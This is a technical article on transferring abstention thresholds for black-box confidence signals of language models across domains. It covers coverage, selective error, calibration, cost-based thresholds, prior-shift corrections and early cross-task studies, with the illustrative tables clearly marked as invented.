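# Transferring abstention thresholds for black-box confidence signals across domains

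## How a confidence threshold decides which questions a model answers

Selective prediction lets a system answer some questions and decline the rest. The idea is older than language models, and *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) cites work on it from 1957. A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. To hold back the doubtful ones, an operator assigns each answer a number, called a confidence signal, and picks a threshold. The system gives every answer that scores at or above the threshold and abstains, or declines to answer, when the score is lower. The operator can then pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

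Operators usually pick the threshold using questions whose answers they already know, such as a trivia collection or a public exam. Users may later ask questions that differ in subject, difficulty or language, but the threshold stays the same. The share of questions the system answers can then change, as can the share of its answers that are wrong.

### What a commercial model returns

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment. These probabilities are a natural confidence signal, but commercial services often withhold them. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through restricted interfaces that expose neither the probabilities nor the model's internal activations.

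The companies' own documentation and forums support this. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) and always leaves the matching field of the response empty. According to an error message reproduced in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The forum threads are users' accounts and are weaker evidence than the documentation.

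A black-box signal is a confidence score computed from the text of a model's replies alone. Sampling those replies has limits. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request, so an operator who wants 20 sampled answers must send 20 requests. With recent Claude models, the operator also cannot change the temperature, the setting that controls how much repeated answers vary.

### Confidence signals computed from text

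Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on four models and four datasets, and no method was best in every case. Many such methods build on a few basic signals, which a single question can illustrate. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question asking for the third president of the United States. The five sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and Jefferson is correct.

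The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as C = n/K, where K is the number of samples and n is the count of the most common answer. Here C is 2/5, or 0.40. With four answer options, C is always at least 0.25 because some option must get at least a quarter of the samples. With free answers, it can fall to 1/K because all K samples can differ. Free answers also need a rule for deciding that "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" are the same. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used another language model to decide this.

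Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model gives when asked how sure it is. For example, if the model replies "Thomas Jefferson, 90%", the score is 0.90. Tian and colleagues tried asking for the probability in the same reply as the answer and asking for it afterward. They also let models choose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people.

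For self-evaluation, the operator shows the model its own proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the score. When a service does not provide that probability, Tian and colleagues ask the question several times and use the share of "True" replies, so seven out of ten gives a score of 0.70. Wang and Zhang describe a version that allows a third reply and scores "Correct" as 1, "Not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0. The operator can also leave out the proposed answer and ask the model whether it can answer the question.

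Agreement between different models scores an answer by the share of other models that give the same one. If the first model says Jefferson, and one of two other models agrees while the other says Adams, the score is 0.50. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) built more elaborate versions in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. In one, other models argue for rival answers, and the system abstains if the first model changes its answer in most of the trials.

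Agreement of this kind is most useful when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, warn that errors may be correlated across models. Ding measured the overlap on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (67%, compared with 31% expected by chance).

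The same correct answer has received scores of 0.40, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 from the four signals. The 0.40 comes from the printed samples, and the other three scores are invented for illustration. With a threshold of 0.60, the model would give the answer if the signal were stated confidence or self-evaluation, but withhold it if the signal were either kind of agreement. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the signal it was chosen for.

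### Coverage and selective error

Write s for the score of an answer and τ for the threshold. The system answers when s ≥ τ. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define the two quantities that describe the result, which for a finite set of questions come to:

coverage(τ) = questions with s ≥ τ ÷ all questions

selective error(τ) = wrong answers with s ≥ τ ÷ questions with s ≥ τ

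Luo and colleagues call the second quantity selective risk. The invented example below has ten questions, sorted from highest to lowest score, with two signals for each. In each row, the last three columns describe a threshold set at that row's score, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Question | Answer | Agreement rate | Stated confidence | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong given + right withheld |
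|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10% | 0% | 5 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.98 | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| 3 | right | 0.85 | 0.97 | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.96 | 40% | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 50% | 20% | 3 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.92 | 60% | 17% | 2 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.90 | 70% | 29% | 3 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.35 | 0.88 | 80% | 38% | 4 |
| 9 | right | 0.25 | 0.85 | 90% | 33% | 3 |
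| 10 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 | 100% | 40% | 4 |

Plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve usually rises to the right because lowering the threshold lets in less reliable answers, but it is jagged on a small sample. Here the error jumps to 25% at question 4 and falls to 17% by question 6. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the error across all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. For a finite set, it is the average of the selective-error column, which is 0.20 here.

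Real scores contain ties, which the table leaves out. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold must accept or withhold tied answers together, so a score with V distinct values has at most V usable thresholds. Agreement over five samples has at most five possible values. Stated confidence is coarser than its scale suggests. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six models, given a scale from 0 to 100, used only 15 to 28 different numbers.

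### Three rules for choosing the threshold

An operator with labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers, can start from the accuracy that the application needs. For a target accuracy a, the rule is:

τ = the lowest threshold with selective error(τ) ≤ 1 − a

The system answers the most questions at the lowest such threshold. With a target of 90%, the agreement-rate threshold in the table is 0.85 and the system answers three questions. Kamath and colleagues similarly judge methods by the greatest coverage they achieve at a chosen error level. The error in the formula is only the error observed on the labelled sample, and some methods replace it with an upper bound that holds with a stated probability.

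Where the constraint is workload, for example because human staff can take over only one question in five, the operator fixes a target coverage c:

τ = the highest threshold with coverage(τ) ≥ c

For 80% coverage, the threshold is 0.35, and 38% of the answers given are wrong. Setting the threshold by target coverage requires only confidence scores, but without labels the operator can't measure the error rate. When scores tie at the threshold, the results can depend heavily on how the ties are counted. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes an attempt to split each model's stated confidences at the median, which amounts to a target coverage of 50%. Counting ties as high made the signal look valid for 31 of 33 models, while counting them as low made it look invalid for 28.

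Feng and colleagues treat a wrong answer given and a right answer withheld as equally bad, and look for the smallest total:

τ = the threshold that minimises (wrong answers with s ≥ τ) + (right answers with s < τ)

The smallest total in the table is 2, at a threshold of 0.60. Dividing the total by the number of questions and subtracting the result from 1 gives abstain accuracy, a metric that Feng and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues both report. Here it is 80%. The equal weights are a choice, and in medicine or law a wrong answer may do far more harm than a missing one. An operator who counted each wrong answer three times would raise the threshold to 0.85.

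The same ten questions yield thresholds of 0.85, 0.35 and 0.60, depending on the rule. The rule also determines what can go wrong on new questions. A threshold that gave 90% accuracy may give less, and one that sent a fifth of the questions to staff may send half.

### Ranking and calibration

In the table, the agreement rate and the stated confidence put the ten questions in the same order. They therefore have the same risk-coverage curve, and either could serve the operator equally well. They also have the same AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A random ranking would average 0.5.

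The threshold that minimises the total is still different for each signal, at 0.60 for the agreement rate and 0.92 for stated confidence. If an operator applied 0.60 to the stated confidences, the model would answer all ten questions and get 40% of them wrong. If the operator applied 0.92 to the agreement rates, the model would answer only one question.

The two signals differ in calibration, which is how closely a score matches the frequency of right answers at that score. If a signal is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers into bins by score, taking the absolute gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. With two bins of five questions each, the agreement rates average 0.83 and 0.37 and the accuracies are 0.80 and 0.40, so the ECE is 0.03. The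 stated confidences average 0.97 and 0.87 with the same accuracies, so their ECE is 0.32.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The Brier score is 0.18 for the agreement rates and 0.32 for the stated confidences.

If a score is calibrated, some thresholds are predictable without a search. Luo and colleagues observe that under perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the selective error below 20%. The equal-weights rule would likewise put the threshold at 0.5, because answers scoring above that are more likely right than wrong. On the agreement rates, 0.5 gives the same decisions as 0.60. But a calibrated signal is not always useful. Tian and colleagues describe a system that guesses at random between two options and always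 reports 50% confidence. Its ECE is perfect, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

In real measurements too, two confidence signals can rank answers about equally well but differ greatly in calibration. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, a set of school-type science questions. ECE was 0.256 when they used the agreement rate over ten samples as the confidence score, and 0.065 when they prompted the model for four candidate answers and a probability for each. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage was nearly the same, at 0.752 and 0.763. Reporting only AUROC or a similar area can therefore hide a change that would make a fixed threshold unreliable, so formal conditions for transfer must cover both the scale of the score and its ordering.

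### What counts as a new domain

The source domain is the set of questions the operator used to tune the threshold, and the target domain is the set the system then applies it to. Kamath and colleagues treat each dataset as a domain. Their source questions were about Wikipedia paragraphs, and their other datasets drew on news articles, web snippets and trivia. Gourabathina and colleagues group nine datasets under broader headings such as mathematics and knowledge, reading comprehension, and biases and safety.

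The most obvious change of domain is a change of subject, but difficulty can also change within a subject, as between school chemistry and graduate chemistry. Answer format directly affects the score. The agreement rate stays at or above about a quarter on Ding's four-option questions, but it can fall much lower on competition problems whose answer is any whole number from 0 to 999. The same question can also be asked in a different language or with different accompanying information. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and the predicted probability of a correct answer rose when the prompt included a relevant source document.

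Some target domains also contain questions with no correct answer, so any answer to them counts as an error. Gourabathina and colleagues found that abstain accuracy for abstention based on stated confidence was 13 to 21 percentage points lower on datasets that mixed in such questions than on datasets of answerable questions in the same category.

Datasets usually differ in several ways at once. For example, moving a threshold from free-response trivia to four-option questions in graduate-level science changes the subject, difficulty and format. If selective error then rises, we cannot tell from the rise alone which change caused it.

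## What must stay the same for a threshold to carry over

On any set of questions, three numbers determine what a threshold does:

- p, the accuracy the model would have if it answered every question
- t, the share of its right answers that score at or above the threshold
- f, the share of its wrong answers that score at or above the threshold

The right answers that the system gives make up pt of all questions, and the wrong ones make up (1 − p)f. It follows that:

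coverage = pt + (1 − p)f

selective error = (1 − p)f ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

Suppose p = 0.8, t = 0.75 and f = 0.15 on the source domain. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The system gives 600 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so coverage is 63% and selective error is 30/630, or 4.8%. The operator then applies the same threshold to a target domain. The table shows three invented outcomes.

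| Domain | p | t | f | Right answers given per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 600 | 30 | 63% | 4.8% |
| Only accuracy falls | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 375 | 75 | 45% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy falls and wrong answers score higher | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 375 | 225 | 60% | 37.5% |
| All scores fall | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 240 | 6 | 24.6% | 2.4% |

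When only accuracy falls, the error more than triples, even though the threshold still lets through the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. Coverage drops by 18 points, which might alert the operator.

Coverage gives almost no such warning if wrong answers also score higher. It falls only from 63% to 60%, while the error rises to nearly eight times its original value. An operator who monitored only the abstention rate would probably conclude that the threshold still worked.

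When all scores fall, the system makes fewer errors than before but withholds three-quarters of its answers, most of them right. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answered 28.8% of one multiple-choice collection with a threshold tuned on another, compared with 69.5% with a threshold tuned on the same collection. Two other models answered nothing with the transferred threshold. Coverage can also fall while the error rate stays about the same. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) found that showing a model fewer video frames cut coverage from 63.7% to 53.7% at an error of about 9%.

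### The exact condition

Dividing the right answers given by the wrong answers given makes the condition for transfer easier to see:

right answers given ÷ wrong answers given = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [t ÷ f]

The system gives p/(1 − p) × t/f right answers for every wrong one, where p is its accuracy before abstention, and t and f are the fractions of right and wrong answers that pass the threshold. On the source domain this product is 4 × 5 = 20. If only accuracy falls, to 50%, it is 1 × 5 = 5. The selective error carries over exactly when the product stays the same. For coverage to carry over as well, pt and (1 − p)f must each stay the same.

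Keeping p, t and f constant is sufficient but not necessary, because changes in them can cancel out. A target domain with p = 0.70, t = 0.857 and f = 0.10 also gives 63% coverage and 4.8% error. A good result on one target domain may therefore be a coincidence and may not recur on the next.

An unchanged AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold will carry over either. The AUROC is the area under the curve of t against f across all possible thresholds, so it does not depend on p. When only accuracy falls, the AUROC can stay the same while the error rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. To get back to 4.8% at an accuracy of 0.5, the operator needs a threshold that right answers pass 20 times as often as wrong ones, and such a threshold may not exist. The AUROC can also stay the same when all scores fall but keep their order, in which case a lower threshold would restore the original coverage and error.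 If the scores of wrong answers rise relative to those of right ones, the ranking changes, and moving the threshold may not restore both.

### Question mix, base accuracy and the meaning of a score

A change in p, t and f can come from a change in the mix of questions, in the model's base accuracy, or in what a given score means. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Real users seldom switch entirely from one kind of question to another. Kamath and colleagues model the target as a mixture, in which a share α of questions comes from the source domain and the rest from an unfamiliar one. In their main tests, α is one half. To isolate the effect of a change in mix, suppose that the source domain above had 80% easy questions and 20% hard ones, and that the target domain has 20% easy and 80% hard, with nothing changed within each type.

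| Questions | p | t | f | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| Hard only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 21.0% | 42.9% |
| Source: 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| Target: 20% easy, 80% hard | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 31.5% | 23.8% |

The source row and the target accuracy of 0.5 are the same as before, but the selective error rises from 16.7% to 23.8%. More of the right answers now come from hard questions, where right answers score lower, so t falls along with p.

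A change of mix is the easiest of the three changes to handle. The error on any mixture lies between the lowest and highest errors on its question types, here 2.0% and 42.9%. An operator who has labelled questions of each type, and can count the types in the target domain, can calculate the new coverage and error without labelling more questions. If the error on each type is within the limit, the error on every mixture is as well. The single threshold here does not meet that condition, because its error was very high on hard questions even though its overall error on the source domain was low.

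The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) proposed a similar approach, with one threshold per class, for classifiers whose estimated probabilities contain errors, and reported advantages over a single threshold on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds help only with types that appear in the source domain.

In a pure change in base accuracy, the proportions of right and wrong answers change, but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Statisticians call this label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels. The example with easy and hard questions is not a pure change, because right answers score lower on the hard ones. Harder questions often have lower scores for right answers, so an operator who sees accuracy fall should not assume that the score distributions have stayed the same.

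Third, the same score may correspond to a different chance of being right. On a question with two options, an agreement rate of 0.5 is a tie, the lowest possible value. On a free-answer question, where every sample could have been different, the same rate may be good evidence that the answer is right. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives a difference in the number of options as a plausible reason why one threshold on the highest option probability did not transfer between tasks. Finding out how far a particular model's scores drift in this way requires measurement.

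If a confidence score means different things in different domains, mixing the domains can also damage the ranking. Kamath and colleagues point out that a model miscalibrated on only some of its questions will rank its answers poorly. Suppose a model is well calibrated on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Its wrong answers to unfamiliar questions can outrank its right answers to familiar ones, even if the ranking within each group is good.

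### Correcting the score when only accuracy changes

If the change really is limited to base accuracy, there is an exact correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) set it out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their example is a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then used on new cases, of whom an unknown share have the disease. Applied to right and wrong answers, the correction multiplies the odds:

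new odds = old odds × [target p ÷ (1 − target p)] ÷ [source p ÷ (1 − source p)]

A calibrated score of 90% on the source domain means the odds that the answer is right are 9:1. If accuracy falls from 0.8 on the source domain to 0.5 on the target domain, the overall odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the operator divides 9 by 4. The same score then gives odds of 2.25:1, or a probability of 69%. To have a 90% chance of being right on the target domain, an answer needs source odds of 36:1, which is a score of 97.3%.

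The correction keeps the answers in the same order, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.973 has the same effect as recomputing every score. With a coarse signal, the operator may be unable to make this adjustment. The agreement rate over ten samples has no value between 0.9 and 1, so even if it were perfectly calibrated at the source, the operator could raise the threshold above 0.9 only by requiring all ten samples to agree.

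The formula also requires the target accuracy, which the operator usually does not know. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it from unlabelled data. The simpler one solves the coverage formula for p, using the source values of t and f:

target p = (target coverage − f) ÷ (t − f)

With the 45% coverage from the first table, this gives (0.45 − 0.15) ÷ 0.60, or 0.5, which is correct. The other method starts from the source proportions, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing.

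Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, the repeated correction estimated its share at 14.7% and the simpler method at 18.1%. The repeated correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportions. These conditions were favourable because the researchers drew the new data from the same two classes and changed only the proportions, as the correction assumes.

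### Thresholds set by costs

The correction changes the threshold because the same score now stands for a lower probability. If the score is a true probability on both domains, a threshold based on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions needs no correction. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best way for a recognition system to reject doubtful cases.

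Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) derive the rule for a language-model agent that queries hospital records, in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and withholding the answer to an answerable question earns nothing. If s is the probability that an answer is right, giving it earns s − (1 − s)λ on average. That is at least zero when:

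s ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A penalty of 1 corresponds to the equal-weights rule, which treats giving a wrong answer and withholding a right one as equally bad. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the formula in reverse, proposing that tests of language models state a threshold τ in the instructions and deduct τ ÷ (1 − τ) points for a mistake.

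Chow's rule decides whether to answer each question from the chance that the answer is right, regardless of overall accuracy or the mix of questions. Its threshold therefore carries over to any domain where the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions are the same and the score is still a true probability.

Both conditions can fail. An operator who moves from trivia to medical questions may want a penalty λ of 9 instead of 1, and should then raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 even if the score is perfectly calibrated. The value of abstaining can change too. Song and colleagues use a scoring rule that also awards a point for declining a question that the database cannot answer. If the probability of such a question is ε, the exact threshold becomes (λ + ε) ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of 4 and a 10% chance, it rises from 0.80 to 0.82. In their tests, using the exact threshold changed no reported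 score by more than 0.01.

The condition on the score is much harder to meet. Song and colleagues note that the rule is optimal only for calibrated probabilities, and they calibrate their scores on labelled questions before applying it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests calibration from another domain. Moon took self-evaluation scores from 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, converted them into probabilities of being right using labelled questions from one dataset, and then applied cost-based thresholds to another dataset. The scores came from the models' internal probabilities, so they were not a black-box signal, but the same logic applies to black-box scores.

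With labels from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. It scored worse than a system that always abstains, which means, under the scoring rule for that threshold, that fewer than 75% of its answers were right. With labels from PopQA, the system abstained too often on TriviaQA. It still beat a prompt that simply gave the model the option to abstain when the threshold was 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75. The penalty for wrong answers was the same in both directions, so the failure came from the confidence scores.

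If only base accuracy has changed, the operator can combine Chow's rule with the odds correction. When accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5, thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 rise to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.973 on the uncorrected scores.

### What perfect calibration leaves open

Many operators set a target error rate, such as at most 10% of answers wrong, or a target coverage, such as 80% of questions answered, rather than thinking in terms of costs. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove that the best policy for either target, as for Chow's aim, is to give the answers with the lowest chance of error and reject the rest, randomizing among ties if necessary. The cutoff for Chow's aim follows directly from the cost of rejecting, but the cutoff for a target error rate or coverage depends on the whole distribution of questions and answers.

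The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 questions in each domain. The score takes only three values and is perfectly calibrated in both domains, so exactly 15% of the answers that score 0.85 are wrong.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0.95 | 500, of which 25 wrong | 100, of which 5 wrong |
| Answers scoring 0.85 | 300, of which 45 wrong | 300, of which 45 wrong |
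| Answers scoring 0.50 | 200, of which 100 wrong | 600, of which 300 wrong |
| Chow's threshold for a penalty of 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coverage and selective error at 0.80 | 80%, 8.8% | 40%, 12.5% |
| Lowest available threshold with at most 10% error | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Highest available threshold with at least 80% coverage | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Chow's threshold is right for both domains, but on the target domain coverage halves and the error rises by almost half. An operator who chose 0.85 on the source domain to keep the error under 10% would exceed that limit on the target domain, with an error of 12.5%. To stay within it, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.95, which would reduce coverage to 10%. An operator who wanted 80% coverage would have to lower the threshold to 0.50 and accept an error of 35%.

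If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.80 caps the error among the answers given at 20%. The actual error is the average of 1 − s over those answers, where s is an answer's score, so it is close to zero when most scores are close to 1 and close to 20% when most are just above 0.80.

Coverage has no corresponding limit. A perfectly calibrated system could answer every question on one domain and none on the next. In tests by Song and colleagues, coverage fell sharply as the threshold rose. With GPT-4o as the agent and a penalty of 1, their system answered 55% of the questions and got 69% of those right. At penalties of 4 and 9, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, it gave few or no answers with each of the five agents they used.

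### What unlabelled questions can reveal

Labelling target questions takes time and expertise, whereas scoring them takes only a few model calls. If the scores are calibrated on the target domain, the operator can find the error rate without labels by averaging 1 − s over the answers given. Chow noted that the error rate follows from the rejection rates. In the table above, the 100 answers at 0.95 and the 300 at 0.85 give the correct error rate of 12.5%.

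But the operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether they are calibrated. If half of the target answers scoring 0.85 were wrong, instead of 15%, the operator would see the same scores and again calculate an error of 12.5%, while the real error would be 155 out of 400, or 39%.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the distribution of unlabelled target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. This also requires an assumption about the shift that specifies how the target labels depend on the inputs.

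The proof uses two target domains that have the same inputs but different label probabilities for some of them. It also uses a classifier that, for each of those inputs, predicts a label that is more probable in the second domain than in the first. This classifier makes more errors in the first domain, even though the unlabelled data are the same in both. The theorem is about accuracy over all inputs, but the argument also covers selective error, because selective error is just the error rate on the inputs that the system answers.

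Garg and colleagues add an example in which two standard assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, both fit the same data but lead to different error rates. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not, and every target input could also occur in the source. The four cases at the start of this section allow a similar comparison if the operator knows p, t and f on the source domain but sees only the new coverage. If the scores within right and within wrong answers have kept their distributions, the formula from Saerens and colleagues gives the new accuracy, and from it the error. If instead the answers above the threshold are as reliable as before, the error is still 4.8%.

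| What happened | Coverage | True selective error | Error inferred if only accuracy changed | Error inferred if answers above the threshold are as reliable as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy fell | 45% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy fell and wrong answers scored higher | 60% | 37.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| All scores fell | 24.6% | 2.4% | 51.2% | 4.8% |

The correction works perfectly in the top row but is badly wrong in the other two. In the middle row it estimates accuracy at 0.75 when the true value is 0.5, so it misses most of the errors. In the bottom row it estimates accuracy at 0.16 when the true value is still 0.8, and an operator who believed the estimate would shut down a system that is nearly always right when it answers.

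A complete set of target scores is more informative than coverage at one threshold, and can sometimes rule out the assumption that only accuracy has changed. If that assumption holds, a single value of p must account for the coverage at every threshold. When no value does, something else has changed too. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption, because other changes could have produced the same scores.

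Unlabelled data can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a threshold on the source data so that the share of answers above it equals the source accuracy. They then estimate target accuracy as the share of target answers above the same threshold. The estimate is right when as many wrong target answers fall above the threshold as right ones fall below it, because the two errors then cancel. The method therefore relies on a threshold that carries over.

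They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, with some text classifiers. On four collections of images, the estimate was off by an average of 4.2 to 10.3 percentage points when the target images showed the same subcategories of object as the source, and by 6.6 to 18.3 points when the subcategories were new. The method beat the alternatives they tried in most comparisons, but it was least reliable on unfamiliar material, where an operator most needs the estimate.

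Another approach gives more weight to the source questions that most resemble the target ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. Without weights, the usual guarantees need exchangeability, which means roughly that source and target questions behave like draws from one pool. The standard weighted method they build on is valid if the correct answer depends on the prompt in the same way in both domains. This is often reasonable for factual questions, since the capital of France is the same in every dataset. The greater difficulty is that the source may contain few questions like the new ones, and weighting cannot make up for missing questions. Lin and colleagues also note that reliable weights are very hard to estimate for raw text, so they compare numerical summaries of the prompts instead.

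At 60% coverage, the table is consistent with an error rate of either 6.3% or 37.5% among the answers given. A few labels can settle which is right, even when thousands of scores cannot. If the operator checked 40 of these answers at random, they would find two or three errors on average at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one.

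## Early cross-task studies of self-evaluation, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups tested confidence signals on questions unlike those used to train or tune them. They knew the correct answers to the new questions, so they could measure errors that an operator with unlabelled questions can only estimate. However, most reported ranking or calibration, and none of the studies below tuned a threshold on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. One study published enough figures to work out how well a transferred threshold would have worked.

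### Reading comprehension on unfamiliar passages

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model answers by picking out a stretch of words from the passage. It correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD test questions, but only 18% to 48% of those in five other datasets. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of the other datasets.

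The simplest confidence score was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. As an alternative, the researchers trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It used seven features: the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. In the main version, half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from a second dataset, always different from the one used in the test.

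| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

These figures measure how well the scores rank questions. The researchers sorted the test questions by score and used the answer key to find the largest share that the system could answer at the required accuracy. An operator facing new questions without an answer key would not know which score to use as the cutoff.

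An operator who chose the lowest threshold that gave at least 80% accuracy on SQuAD alone would have let every answer through, because the model already exceeds 80% there without abstaining. On the mixed test sets, the same threshold would have given full coverage and an average accuracy of about 60%.

Even the threshold that gave 80% accuracy on the mixture treated its two halves very differently. When the score was the model's own probability, 92% of the answers given to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 58% of those given to the other questions. Most of the gap came from base accuracy. Before abstention, the model gave about 4.2 right answers for every wrong one on SQuAD and about 0.64 on the other datasets. The threshold multiplied the first ratio by roughly 2.9 and the second by roughly 2.2, so it was only somewhat worse at filtering the unfamiliar questions. (The calculation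 is approximate because it uses averages over the five datasets.)

The model's probabilities fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to match its lower accuracy. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. The calibrator narrowed this difference, especially when its second dataset resembled the new questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, were each useful for calibrating on the other, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

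Both scores rely on the model's probabilities, so neither is a black-box signal. When Kamath and colleagues removed those probabilities from the calibrator and left only the two lengths, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6%.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) extended the comparison to 17 datasets. The tasks included question answering, spotting duplicate sentences, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. No method consistently and considerably beat using the model's highest probability as a confidence score.

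One calibrator in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* helped much less on unfamiliar datasets than on the dialogue dataset that supplied its training questions. It cut the area under the risk-coverage curve from 7.4% to 3.9% on the dialogue dataset, but only from 53.6% to 52.4% on unfamiliar datasets, according to the paper's appendix. The calibrator had exploited a pattern that need not hold on other data, in which the model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral".

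The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so its large rise on unfamiliar data does not by itself mean that the ranking got worse. With a random ranking, for example, the area equals the error rate over all questions.

### Stated confidence on new kinds of arithmetic

Stated confidence requires no access to a model's probabilities. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to give its confidence as a percentage after each answer. The target percentage for each question was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of problem. For example, if GPT-3 solved 59% of a certain kind of subtraction problem, the target for every problem of that kind was 59%.

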